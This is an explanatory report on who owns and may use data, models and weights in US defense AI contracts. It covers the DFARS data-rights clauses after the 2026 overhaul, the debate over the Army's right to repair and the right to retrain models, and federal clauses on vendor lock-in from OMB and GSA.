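# Who should own the data, models and weights in US defense AI contracts

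## How defense contracts divide rights in data, software and models

When the US military buys an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the contract determines who may use, copy, retrain and pass on its parts. The government seldom becomes the owner of the data, model or weights a vendor brings, but it can still do a great deal with them. What it can do depends mostly on who paid for each part and on whether the contract requires the vendor to deliver a copy.

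In a military AI system, the government supplies data such as drone imagery or maintenance records. The vendor supplies the data it used to train its model, the code that runs the model, and the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which, with the code, determine how it behaves. A base model is a general model that the vendor trained before any government work began. Further training for a military task, known as fine-tuning, changes the base weights or adds a smaller set of new ones. When the system is used, it produces outputs, such as a label on a photograph or a draft report, and usage records that show what soldiers asked, what they corrected and where the model failed. Those records are valuable to anyone who wants to train the next version.

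An agency may own any of these parts, have a licence to it, possess a copy or use it remotely. The owner holds title and keeps every right that it has not given away. A licence is permission to do particular things with something that another party owns. Possession means having a copy on a machine that the government controls. An agency can also use a model without having a copy, by sending questions to the vendor's servers and receiving answers. It can have one of these forms of control or access without another. For example, it may possess a file that it cannot lawfully share, or have a broad licence to a file that it has never received.

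Most Defense Department contracts follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Under its *Subpart 227.71*, the government receives an irrevocable licence, which lawyers call "data rights", and the contractor keeps all other rights. The department's stated policy is to acquire only the data and rights it needs. Officials generally may not require bidders to give up rights in privately developed technology to win a contract, but they may consider a bidder's restrictions when comparing offers.

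### Which text is in force

Since 1 February 2026, contracting officers (the officials who sign for the government) have used the Defense Department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* in place of the published DFARS Part 227. The department issued this class deviation, an instruction to depart from the published wording, in January 2026. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes a rewrite in two phases, with deviations first and then formal rulemaking, including public comment.

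Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* that rulemaking has begun for the government-wide regulation. The published DFARS still had its old structure on 7 May 2026, the date of the current version of *Subpart 227.4* (2026). The deviation applies until the department withdraws it or writes it into the permanent rules. The department's list, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, showed no revision to it in April 2026. Anyone reading a contract from late 2026 should still check the dates printed on its clauses.

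For the rights discussed here, the rewrite changed the clause numbers more than the substance. Clause 252.227-7989 now covers both noncommercial technical data and noncommercial software, which previously had separate clauses (-7013 and -7014). Clause -7990 replaces -7015 for commercial technical data. Clause -7993 replaces the small-business clause, -7018, whose older text remains in the eCFR's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Technical Data and Computer Software* (2025). The new drafting is rough in places. For example, the label that vendors must put on restricted software still cites -7014, a number the deviation eliminates.

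### The funding test

The government's licence in a component depends first on whether the component is commercial. Software is commercial if it has nongovernmental uses and a company has sold or licensed it to the public, or offered to. No DFARS clause sets the government's rights in commercial software. The government accepts the licence that the company gives its other customers, unless that licence conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet the military's needs, and it gets further rights only if the company agrees. For a well-known model on the open market, the vendor's standard terms therefore matter more than the funding rules.

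If the component is not commercial software, the officer has to decide whether it is software or technical data. Technical data includes engineering drawings, test reports and manuals. A trained model is hard to classify as one or the other.

Rights also depend on who paid for development. Development is at private expense if the company charged none of the cost directly to a government contract, even if it charged the work to overhead accounts, which the rules call indirect cost pools. If it charged only part of the cost directly to a government contract, the funding is mixed. When a company overruns a fixed-price contract and pays to finish the job itself, the extra spending does not count, so a firm cannot turn a government-funded program into a jointly funded one by underbidding. For technical data about a piece of equipment, the test is who paid to develop the equipment, not who paid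 for the drawing.

The officer applies this test at the lowest practicable level, which for software can be a single subroutine. One product may therefore come under several licences.

| Licence | When it arises | What the government may do | Current clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government paid for all the development; also some categories whoever paid | Use and share for any purpose, and let others do so | 252.227-7989 |
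| Government purpose rights | Mixed funding | Use freely inside government; share outside for government purposes, including competitive purchasing; rights become unlimited after a term, normally five years | 252.227-7989 |
| Limited rights (technical data) | Private funding | Use inside government; share outside only in narrow cases such as emergency repair | 252.227-7989 |
| Restricted rights (noncommercial software) | Private funding | Run on one computer at a time, keep backups, modify; share outside only in narrow cases | 252.227-7989 |
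| Specially negotiated licence | Both sides agree | Whatever they agree, but never less than limited or restricted rights | 252.227-7989 |
| Commercial software licence | Software is commercial | Whatever the vendor's licence allows | None |
| Commercial technical data licence | Private funding, commercial product | Use inside government, with wider rights in some categories | 252.227-7990 |
| Small-business research rights | Work under the federal small-business research programs | Limited or restricted rights for 20 years from award, then government purpose rights without end | 252.227-7993 |

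Some of these terms have odd effects on AI. The five-year period for government purpose rights starts when the parties sign the contract that requires the development, not when the software is delivered. A company that takes three years to build a jointly funded tool therefore has only two years left as the sole commercial user, unless it negotiated a longer period. Restricted rights date from a time when programs ran on single machines. Unless the contract permits more, only one terminal or processor may have access to the program. A large model that runs across many chips and serves hundreds of users would break that limit.

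Under the small-business clause, the government can pay for all of the work and still get only the narrowest licence for two decades, even though its rights normally depend on what it funded. The same limits apply to follow-on work funded by other programs, if that work derives from the original research. An agency may negotiate for broader rights only after it has awarded the contract, and may not make the award depend on getting them.

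### Rights without a copy

A software licence is of little use to an agency that has no copy of the software. The rights clauses do not require the contractor to deliver one, so the contract must require delivery separately. Under the deviation, officials must specify what the contractor will deliver and when, and should give each item its own line and price where they can.

Evans and Conroy (2024), lawyers for contractors, point out in *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* that the Pentagon can acquire rights in software without delivery, but can use its rights in a database only once it has the database. They advise companies to look for contract terms that might amount to a delivery requirement, such as broad lists of deliverables. By changing those terms, they write, a contractor may keep datasets from the government "even if it theoretically has the right to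 use them".

If a contract includes clause 252.227-7995, on deferred ordering, officials may order data or software that they failed to request at the start. They may do this up to three years after they accept the last item or the contract terminates, whichever is later. The clause covers only material "generated" under the contract, which the rules define as material first created in performing it. It doesn't cover base weights that the vendor trained beforehand, so an agency that forgot to order them has to negotiate for them.

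Defense Department guidance tells planners to consider access agreements and escrow as well as delivery. Under an access agreement, officials view, download or modify material in a repository that the contractor controls. In escrow, a third party holds the material until an event named in the contract occurs. The guidance also has a long list of items to consider ordering, from source code and build procedures to databases and data sets. The list does not name weights, but it ends with anything else necessary to deploy and operate the software.

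A vendor that wants to restrict the government's use of what it delivers must also label it. If noncommercial software arrives without a restrictive label, officials presume that the government has unlimited rights in it, and the vendor normally has six months to ask to add the label. A vendor that delivers model weights without a label could therefore lose valuable rights in them.

### Are weights software or data?

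None of the definitions in the deviation mentions a trained model. "Computer software" includes programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced, recreated ...". A "computer database" is a "collection of data" stored in a form a computer can process. "Technical data" is "recorded information" that is "of a scientific or technical nature", excluding software.

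Weights fit the software definition fairly well. Nobody could recreate the working program without them, so they seem to be related material of the kind the definition describes, even though they are not instructions in the ordinary sense, since separate code reads them and does the arithmetic. Weights also fit a literal reading of the database definition, because a file of weights is a collection of numbers that a computer can process. Each definition excludes what the other covers, so the text doesn't settle which one applies. If weights are a database, they are probably technical data as well. Evans and Conroy note that databases can be technical data, though a database with no scientific or technical content may fall outside the Pentagon's standard rights altogether.

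The software reading looks stronger, and it matches a passing description by Evans and Conroy of parameters updated by machine learning as a modification to code. If weights were technical data instead, the government would have limited rights rather than restricted rights in noncommercial, privately funded weights, and the one-computer rule would no longer apply inside government. The government also gets unlimited rights in technical data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation or training, whoever paid for the development, except for detailed manufacturing or process data. Clause -7990 has a similar rule for commercial products. Because a model cannot operate without its weights, the Pentagon could then give a company's rival weights that the company had paid for entirely, if the Pentagon held a copy.

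Evans and Conroy report that the department has historically read the operation-and-maintenance category very broadly, and they warn that it might try to use the category to override commercial licences for datasets. Applying the category to weights would go further, and vendors would have good arguments against it. The category seems to cover information that helps someone run a product, whereas weights are part of the product. Clause -7990 also excludes commercial software from its definition of a commercial product, so a vendor could argue that the clause does not cover data belonging to a software model at all.

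The 2026 rewrite did not settle how weights are classified, and Evans and Conroy cite no court or board decision on them. The department's 2025 guidance on AI intellectual property does not amend the clauses. The parties can avoid the problem by naming the weights in a specially negotiated licence and stating what the government may do with them.

Even if everyone agrees that weights are software, it can be hard to establish who paid for them. As Evans and Conroy observe, when a company retrains a neural network under a government contract, the new training may alter relatively few of the network's nodes, but the company may lack the records to prove it. The burden of showing private expense generally falls on the contractor. If nobody can separate the government-funded changes from the rest, the "lowest practicable" level for determining who paid may be the whole model. The government could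 then claim government purpose rights in all the weights after paying a small fraction of their cost.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company has trained an image-recognition model with its own money and licenses it to the public. The Army pays the company $10 million for a fine-tuning layer, a separate file of added weights that adapts the model to spot vehicles from the air. The company and the Army share the cost of a new software tool for testing the adapted model, and the Army supplies the imagery. The example rests on three assumptions: weights are software, the layer and the tool are not commercial, and the contract orders delivery of both.

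| Part | Who paid | The Army's position | What the Army could hand to a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Company | The company's public licence | Nothing, unless that licence allows it |
| Fine-tuning layer | Army | Unlimited rights | The layer, for any purpose |
| Test tool | Both | Government purpose rights for five years, then unlimited rights | The tool, for government work only until the term ends |
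| Imagery | Army | The Army's own data; it needs no licence from the company | The imagery, subject to secrecy rules |

The layer is the Army's strongest purchase on paper, but it may be the least useful in practice. It consists of adjustments to one particular set of base weights and does nothing without them, so a competitor who received it could not run it on a different model. The imagery and the test tool would help the competitor far more, because it could use them to train and check a layer for its own model. Before receiving the tool, the competitor must accept limits on use and disclosure, either in a signed agreement or through a clause in its own government contract.

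This result also depends heavily on the assumption that the layer is not commercial. Software remains commercial after a "minor modification", which is defined to include any change of a type that companies customarily provide in the commercial marketplace. AI companies fine-tune models for ordinary customers, so the vendor could argue that the adapted model is still a commercial product and that the Army's $10 million bought only the standard licence. A careful contracting officer would settle the point in writing before paying.

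If the company had fine-tuned the base weights directly instead of adding a separate file, it would have no layer to hand over, only a single model with a disputed funding history. If it had done the work under a small-business research award, the Army would have restricted rights in the layer for 20 years, despite having paid for all of it.

### Contracts outside the DFARS

None of these defaults applies to an other transaction agreement, a contract that Congress allows the department to make outside the ordinary acquisition rules, chiefly for research and prototypes. The Pentagon used this form for its 2025 agreements with four AI companies. The two sides negotiate rights from scratch, with no funding test unless they write one, no five-year term, and no presumption in the government's favor when the vendor delivers a file without a label. An official may ask for the base weights as a condition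 of the deal, which the DFARS would generally forbid. A vendor may also offer less than restricted rights, and if the official accepts, no standard clause supplies the missing rights.

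## The Army's right-to-repair push and the right to retrain a model

The military services had trouble with missing data rights long before they bought AI models. Until the early 1990s, the Pentagon routinely bought complete technical data packages, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. These packages contain the drawings and specifications that let a government depot or a competing firm repair an item or make parts for it. The practice began to change during the Clinton administration. By 2001, according to the lawyer Roland Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, buyers were to acquire only the rights they absolutely needed under official guidance.

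In July 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the results in a report that Trope quotes at length. GAO found that the Army and Air Force could not maintain several systems as planned because they lacked rights to technical data. The systems included the C-17 and C-130J transport planes, the F-22 fighter and the armored Humvee. The services had planned to repair equipment in their own depots, find new suppliers or invite competing bids for spare parts, and they had to change those plans. The Air Force, for example, wanted government depots to be able to maintain the C-17 in a national emergency, but some subcontractors declined to hand over the data. GAO blamed decisions made at the time of purchase and urged the department to secure its rights early, when it has the most bargaining power.

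Buying the data later can be very expensive. In *Who Controls the Wrench*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that when an Army helicopter program wanted to maintain its own rotor blades, the manufacturer asked $990 million for the technical data. An Army drone program that was studying whether to do its own depot repairs received a quote of $2 billion. Both figures are asking prices, which can be high when the seller has no competitor.

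### Where the rights go missing

Nineteen years after the GAO report, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General examined how well the Air Force planned for data. Its *Audit of Data License Rights in Air Force Weapon System Contracts* (2025) covers four of 63 programs, too few to represent the whole service. The four programs were a tail kit for a nuclear bomb, a rescue helicopter, a communications upgrade for a tanker aircraft and a flying command post.

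Before a program office invites bids, it is supposed to ask its engineers, trainers and other staff what data they will need. For programs worth more than $5 million, a board then checks the answers. Only the command-post office could show that it had completed both steps. It also made bidders set out their proposed rights inside a virtual model of the aircraft, and it secured at least government purpose rights in the interfaces between the aircraft's modules. Staff on the tanker upgrade thought someone might have asked staff what data they would need in 2011, for the original aircraft. The helicopter office held its review by email and conference call and had no minutes.

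The auditors still concluded that the Air Force had "in general" written data rights into its contracts, and three of the four offices had carried out their plans consistently. The exception was the bomb tail kit office. The Air Force had planned to acquire a data package with government purpose rights so that companies could compete to maintain the kit. The first development contract required those rights. The second development contract and the production contract offered the package as an option but omitted the rights. Staff told the auditors this may have been an oversight. Budget cuts then kept the office from exercising the option, so it never got the package and had to rely on the manufacturer.

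The auditors traced the tail-kit failure to a lack of compulsory training. The nine relevant courses take about 21 hours in all. The Air Force agreed with the intent of requiring them but did not commit to doing so. The department also accepted a recommendation that offices keep records of how they decided what data they needed. In November 2025 it replaced its 1993 manual on buying contractors' data. The law firm Burr & Forman notes in *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data* that the new manual applies to both ordinary contracts and other transaction agreements. The Pentagon uses both to buy AI.

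### The repair order and the case against it

On 30 April 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to include right-to-repair provisions in all new contracts and to seek them in existing ones, while preserving the intellectual capital of American industry. It is hard to do both because a company's drawings and diagnostic software are part of its intellectual capital, and they lose some of their value once a competitor can use them for repairs. The order also left the DFARS unchanged, so officials still generally may not require bidders to give up rights in privately funded technology. For existing contracts, the Army can only request the provisions, and the manufacturer can charge for them.

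Army Secretary Dan Driscoll made the case for the policy at an Army convention that autumn by holding up a fin for the external fuel tank of a Black Hawk helicopter. According to CSIS, the vendor charges $14,000 for a replacement. Driscoll's team scanned the part, worked out its design and, within 43 days, printed a prototype for $3,000 that Driscoll called "300 percent stronger". The comparison slightly favors the Army because it sets a vendor's selling price against the cost of printing one prototype. It also doesn't show that the Army's contracts have changed, since the team reverse engineered the part to get around the missing data.

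Commanders mostly argue that repair restrictions hurt readiness. When equipment breaks overseas and nobody nearby is authorized to fix it, the unit has to ship it home or wait for the contractor to send someone. The Marine Corps' second-ranking officer wrote in a letter that contractors' limits on repair data were causing significant problems, according to Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026). *Letter from Senators Warren, Sheehy to House and Senate Armed Services Leadership* cites similar testimony from the nominee to lead the Navy, who called such restrictions dangerous.

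Much money is also at stake, since maintenance and support make up roughly 70% of a weapon's total cost, by CSIS's estimate. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, writes in *The Right to Repair for the United States Military* that contractors don't want to lose this income. It cites a GAO finding that some deliberately bid low and make their profit on later support. That strategy would stop working if the government could open maintenance to competition.

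Companies reply that competitors could then undercut the firm that paid for the research. In *Defense Right to Repair Proposals Shouldn’t Compromise IP, Innovation, or Safety* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute, objects that one bill would have let the department pass privately funded data to a contractor's direct competitors. According to CSIS, investors and shareholders similarly argue that if firms must give away their intellectual property, the investment behind it loses value. Some firms might then stop bidding.

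Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a *Letter to National Defense Industrial Association Debunking Myths About Right to Repair*, dismisses such warnings as "unproven conjectures" that protect large contractors' profits. Some history supports her. CSIS reports that the Navy and Air Force saved significant sums and got more reliable missiles by bringing in second manufacturers in the 1970s and 1980s, though forcing a company to teach its rival was very controversial. It is less clear that this lesson applies to AI. A missile maker has few other customers, whereas a company that sells its model mainly to civilians has more to lose from a leak and can more easily do without the Pentagon.

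Much of the dispute over trade secrets may be avoidable. Rowe and Kearby, in *Trade Secrecy and the Government's Right To Repair*, argue that the law already provides ways to disclose secrets under controls, but the parties have failed to use them. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, an engineering society, opposes broad mandates in *Protecting Innovation While Enabling Readiness* but favors carefully limited access to data. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) suggests licences for a particular use or a fixed period instead of the usual permanent ones. For instance, a licence could let a depot print a part on demand but not use the design for anything else.

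Industry's other main alternative is paid access, or "data as a service". The manufacturer keeps the data, and the government pays each time it makes a repair or produces a part. The government gets the latest data, and the company has a steady income without showing its designs to rivals. But a unit can make the repair only while the manufacturer keeps the service running, and commanders already complain about that dependence.

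CSIS reports that the department has no central store for technical data, so different services have bought the same material twice. The Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon's "Right to Repair" Crusade* cites this as a reason not to collect much more data, a practical objection that is harder for the military to answer. A service that takes over repairs must also keep the data up to date, train people to use it and answer for safety when a modified system fails.

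### Repair in Congress

In 2025 the House and Senate each put repair provisions in their versions of the annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which sets defense policy. The Senate's version would have required contractors to supply "instructions for continued operational readiness", modeled on the maintenance instructions that aircraft makers must provide under civil aviation rules. The House's version would have required "fair and reasonable access" to parts, tools and information, on terms like those a manufacturer gives its resellers, and also included data as a service. After lobbying by defense companies, Congress left the right to repair out of the final act.

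Even if the right-to-repair rules had passed, they might have done little for AI. CSIS notes that they would have covered software as well as tanks but exempted commercial items. A general model that a company already sells to the public would probably have been exempt.

Supporters tried again in 2026, and on 4 June the House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 8800, with a repair amendment from Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. The amendment would ensure that the department can get the technical data it needs for maintenance without depending on contractors' monopolies, Ripon Advance reports in *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). By late July both the House and Senate versions endorsed a military right to repair, and Robertson (2026) expected the final bill to include one, in *Defense right to repair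 spurs debate over contractors' IP rights*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying on the bill in October, when it sent both armed services committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 28 October, Jovovic (2026) still described the issue in *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* as contentious and one that lawmakers had to balance. The previous year's provisions had also been in both chambers' bills before Congress dropped them. Until a final act includes the right, the Army has only Hegseth's order and whatever its officials can negotiate.

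### Retraining as repair

A model can become less accurate as the world changes, even though its weights do not wear out. Suppose the vehicle-spotting model in the earlier example was trained on summer images and starts to miss vehicles once there is snow on the ground. To fix it, engineers collect winter images, label the vehicles in them and resume training from the existing weights. They usually include some of the old images, because a model trained only on new ones can lose skills it had before. They then test the new version on images from both seasons and deploy it if it does well. Where conditions change quickly, they may need to retrain the model as often as every day.

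| Needed for retraining | Purpose | What the Army in the example has |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The starting point for further training | The fine-tuning layer, but the base model only on the vendor's terms |
| Old training data | Preserves existing skills | Its own imagery, but not the data behind the base model |
| New labeled data | Teaches the model the changed conditions | Whatever it collects and labels |
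| Documentation | Tells engineers how the vendor prepared the data and ran the training | Only what the contract ordered |
| Test tool | Shows whether the new version is better | A copy, with government purpose rights |

The Army's ability to retrain the layer depends on its access to the base model. If the Army has a copy and the licence allows it, Army engineers can do the retraining themselves. If they can reach the base model only through the vendor's servers, they need the vendor's help, however broad their rights in the layer are. Driscoll's team could scan a fin because the Army had one, but it could not copy weights that stay on a company's computers.

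A repair clause might also cover less retraining than the Army wants. The House's 2025 wording covered material used to "diagnose, analyze, maintain, or repair" a product. Restoring accuracy in winter fits that description quite well. Teaching the same model to find aircraft looks more like an upgrade, and Trope points out that the government's usual rights in operating and maintenance data don't normally extend to upgrades. Yet engineers would follow much the same procedure in both cases, with different data. A clause that permits one and forbids the other therefore has to define the purpose of the retraining. (The DFARS category for data needed for "operation, maintenance, installation, or training" is no help here, because "training" in that phrase means teaching people to use the equipment.)

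### The supplement on AI programs

On the same day as Hegseth's repair order, the department completed its *DoD IP Guidebook* (2025), which explains how to plan for intellectual property over a program's life. The law firm Wiley notes in *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* that the guidebook creates no new law or regulation. Officials are to write a strategy for each major program, setting out the data and rights the program will need.

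A 15-page supplement, *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, followed on 25 August 2025. Trope quotes its list of possible objectives for an AI program, which include maintaining the system without depending on the contractor, retraining models on new or specialized data, letting the government or outside partners modify the system, and moving it to other platforms or to allies. Others include using commercial technology, controlling cost and safeguarding privately developed intellectual property. These aims often conflict, so each program has to decide which ones are worth paying for.

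The supplement is more useful on how to deal with weights, which the DFARS leaves open. Its "model data" category includes a trained model's weights, biases and other parameters, and it links this data to the ability to "maintain and retrain models" and to modify their behavior. If a program will retrain a model or transfer it across platforms, the strategy should address how the program will secure rights to "training data, model weights, and supporting documentation". This prompts planners to address weights, which they might otherwise have left out, but the supplement gives the department no rights beyond those in the contract.

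Planners should also explain why the government wants each item, with reasons tied to operations, risks and maintenance. This is good advice for dealing with AI companies, because a vendor that knows the government needs to correct the model when the weather changes can offer a narrower licence, or a service, that meets the need without handing over the weights.

### Who controls retraining?

Trope mainly criticizes the phrase "if the program will retrain models" for not saying who would retrain them. It could be the vendor, the department, both together or a competitor of the vendor. The choice matters greatly to an AI company. Companies often keep a model secret because others already know the algorithm behind it, and a competitor would need to work with the model's weights to retrain it. Trope recommends deciding, before negotiating rights, whether the contract will require, allow or prohibit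 retraining, and who will control the aims of any retraining.

Control over the data matters too. Trope imagines that a company builds a model only for aerial reconnaissance and the department then retrains it to pick targets for an armed drone. The company may have assumed this would never happen, or its contract may even forbid it. Department officials might answer that their future missions are classified. A developer without a security clearance could not discuss them, and getting a clearance can take more than a year. The two sides might sign a vague clause because they can't discuss the cases in which it would matter.

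Trope also reads the reference to modifying a model's behavior as a sign that the department cares more about repurposing models than keeping them accurate. The text gives this reading little support, since the preceding line is about being able to maintain and retrain models, but the wording is broad enough to cover both repurposing and upkeep. Trope expects some AI developers to decline to bid if the department favors companies that let it retrain models without restriction. This repeats the old argument that repair rights drive away bidders.

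Service contracts make the problem harder, as the supplement acknowledges. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the government may be unable to change it directly and would need either a right of access to the model or a promise from the vendor to retrain it on request. A useful promise would specify how far accuracy may fall before the vendor must act, how soon it must deliver a corrected version and who tests the result. It might also let the Army keep the new labeled data, so that another vendor could do the work later.

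How much the Army should pay for the right to retrain a model also depends on how long it expects to keep that model. Trope notes that in January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to arrange for vendors' latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. If officials keep to that schedule, rights in one set of base weights may be worth little by the time anyone wants to repair it, and a fine-tuning layer built for those weights will need replacing too. The Army would need its labeled imagery and its test tool again for every new model. The right to retrain is worth far more for systems that stay in the field for years or have to work without a connection to the vendor.

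## Clauses on government data and vendor lock-in

An agency can own all of its data and still find it too slow or expensive to change vendors. For example, the Army needs labeled imagery to retrain its vehicle-spotting model, but a new supplier can use that imagery only if the Army can export it from the old supplier's system in a format that other software can read.

The Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform made by the software company Palantir, shows how this kind of lock-in arises. It puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on a shared map, runs AI models that mark possible targets, and helps staff pass a target on for a decision. Palantir owns the software and licenses it to the military. The government owns the imagery and reports that it feeds in. The models come from more than one supplier, so who owns each one depends on its contract.

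If the Pentagon replaced Maven, the analysts' labels would be harder to move than the image files. A label may record what is in the picture, who confirmed the sighting and which reports mention it, and a new program could not use those links without knowing how the old one arranged them. Engineers would also have to rebuild the connections to each sensor feed and military network and get security approval for them. Staff would then have to recreate the steps by which a target goes from an analyst to a commander, and learn to carry them out on different screens.

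Palantir says publicly that its customers own their data and can export it. Export deals with the files, but much less with the connections and work habits built around the platform. The company can fairly add that a platform open to several suppliers' models makes any one of them easier to replace, though an agency using it may still not be free to change the platform itself. Palantir has also objected to rules in a proposed federal contract clause that would make a platform provider answer for models it does not control, according to the FedScoop article *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

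### What the White House told agencies to put in contracts

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) contains the main government-wide instructions on lock-in in AI contracts. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it as Memorandum M-25-22 on 3 April 2025. It requires contracts to "clearly delineate" what the government and the contractor each own, without specifying which of them should own what. It also directs agencies to revisit their procedures for AI purchases and to use the same terms across contracts where possible.

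Licences should fit the intended use of the AI to avoid lock-in. A narrow licence can be cheaper, but it can cause lock-in if the agency describes its intended use too narrowly. An Army office that expects to retrain a model or move it to another network needs to include those plans in the description.

Agencies should also ensure that the parts needed to run and monitor a system stay available to them "for as long as it may be necessary". This is a right of access and use, which a vendor could satisfy by keeping its service running, without handing over a copy. The requirement is demanding because AI companies regularly retire old models. An agency that has tested and approved one version may need the vendor to keep it in service after other customers have moved on.

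The memo is firmer about lock-in itself. Contracts must include terms that reduce the risk of switching becoming too expensive, though each agency can choose which ones. The options include:

- **Knowledge transfer.** The vendor explains to the agency, or to its next supplier, how the system works.
- **Portability of data and models.** The vendor stores both so that someone else can reuse them without paying for a burdensome conversion.
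- **Rights in what the contract produces.** The agency gets rights to code and models made in performing the contract.
- **Clear licensing and pricing.** The agency can see what it is paying for and what it would cost to leave.

In the earlier Army example, the third option would cover the fine-tuning layer but not the base model it depends on. Model portability does not solve this if the vendor keeps the base weights on its own servers, and the memo never mentions weights.

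When comparing bids, agencies may favor vendors that document their interfaces, license their products as open source, or avoid minimum-spend requirements and bundled discounts. As soon as officials decide not to extend a contract, they should agree with the vendor on the data's format, when access will expire and how the transfer will happen. By then the vendor has little reason to make concessions. The closeout instruction is to carry out "any contractual terms" on these matters, so it helps only agencies that negotiated such terms at the start.

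The memo tells agencies to ensure that contracts permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The bar does not stop a vendor from training a model solely for that agency, which is often what the agency is paying for. It also covers only training, so a company that studied an agency's prompts to plan its next product might not breach it. A separate provision partly addresses this by limiting what vendors may collect and keep to what the contract reasonably requires.

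### Which defense purchases the memo reaches

The memo applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after its publication. It also applies to older contracts if an agency exercises an option to extend them after that date. The agencies it covers include the Pentagon and the military departments, but it exempts the intelligence agencies, several of which belong to the Defense Department, and any AI acquired as a component of a "national security system".

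Federal law defines that term broadly. It includes systems used for intelligence or for commanding forces, systems that form part of a weapon, others that are critical to military missions, and systems that handle classified information under special procedures. It excludes routine business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. Maven, as a command and targeting platform, would be exempt. An unclassified assistant that answers soldiers' questions about their pay, or a tool that forecasts warehouse stock, would normally be covered.

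The memo therefore protects the Pentagon best where lock-in does the least military harm. It provides no substitute protections for exempt systems, so officials have to rely on the department's own guidance, including the August 2025 supplement on AI programs, and on what they can negotiate.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies can order from, has gone further and written a standard clause. Unlike the OMB memo, the clause reaches the military through GSA contracts, so a Pentagon office that orders a chatbot through one can get the clause too.

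In March 2026 GSA circulated a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that was far more favorable to the government than ordinary commercial terms. Agencies buying through GSA usually accept the vendor's standard licence, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, but the draft did not mention that licence. GSA published a revision in June, after companies objected. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two versions.

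| Matter | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Government owns them | Same |
| Fine-tuned models and other custom work | Government owns them | Same |
| Base model | Vendor owns it | Vendor owns it, along with its existing reference material |
| Government's licence to use the system | Any lawful government purpose, for the length of the contract | Only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order |
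| Refusals based on the vendor's own policies | Forbidden, but with no duty to retrain the model or alter its weights | Same |
| Weights and source code | No express protection from disclosure | Vendor need not disclose them |

The March draft also required vendors to transfer to the government any rights they obtained in government data or in works derived from that data. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* concluded that a model fine-tuned under the contract would belong to the government. Under the DFARS, the government would get only a licence to such a model.

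Under the March draft, the government could own a tuned model and still lose it when the contract ended. At that point the vendor had to delete the government's data and custom work, including any tuned model, unless the government told it otherwise in writing. The vendor had to provide tools for exporting data, conversations, uploaded files and knowledge bases in open formats, but the draft did not list model weights among them. An agency that forgot to ask for its tuned model might therefore never hold a copy before the vendor deleted it and certified the deletion. The licence was "irrevocable", but it also lasted only as long as the contract.

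The draft was also unclear about who would own the result if a company fine-tuned its base weights directly. The resulting weights would be custom work, which the government would own, but they would consist largely of a base model that the vendor owned. The definition of custom work excluded intellectual property that existed before the contract, which supports the vendor's claim but doesn't explain how to divide ownership of a single set of weights.

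Another term prohibited proprietary technologies or formats that require additional licensing or "create vendor dependencies". Read literally, this could rule out most closed models, because an agency that builds its work around one depends on the company that runs it. GSA presumably meant file formats and interfaces. The parties to an individual order could agree to change the ownership, portability and change-management terms, so a vendor with enough bargaining power could get many of these protections removed.

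### Industry's objections and the final clause

The June revision met some of the companies' main demands. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the protection for contractors' intellectual property, but wanted GSA to narrow the ownership provisions further. BSA, which represents software companies, also asked for changes to how ownership and licence rights are divided.

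Other companies objected to who would have to comply. GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, Will reports, and Palantir called for the agency to withdraw the rule. Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule and that the clause conflicted with normal commercial practice. Nvidia, the chipmaker, feared that the draft would shut models with publicly downloadable weights out of government work. The draft would have required contractors to pass obligations on to the companies that publish those models, even though such companies may never see any government data.

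In a July letter, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies argued that models with published weights help users avoid dependence on a single provider. The companies had a commercial interest in the argument, but it is sound up to a point. An agency that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a contract ends and can hire someone else to retrain it. It would still have to move its labels, connections and workflows.

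GSA released the final text of its clause at the end of September 2026 as a class deviation, the same device the Pentagon used to rewrite its data-rights rules. The clause's effective date was 19 October, but contracting officers could use it at once and add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to put it into its main Schedule contracts on 6 November (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is to follow, but GSA has not set dates for it.

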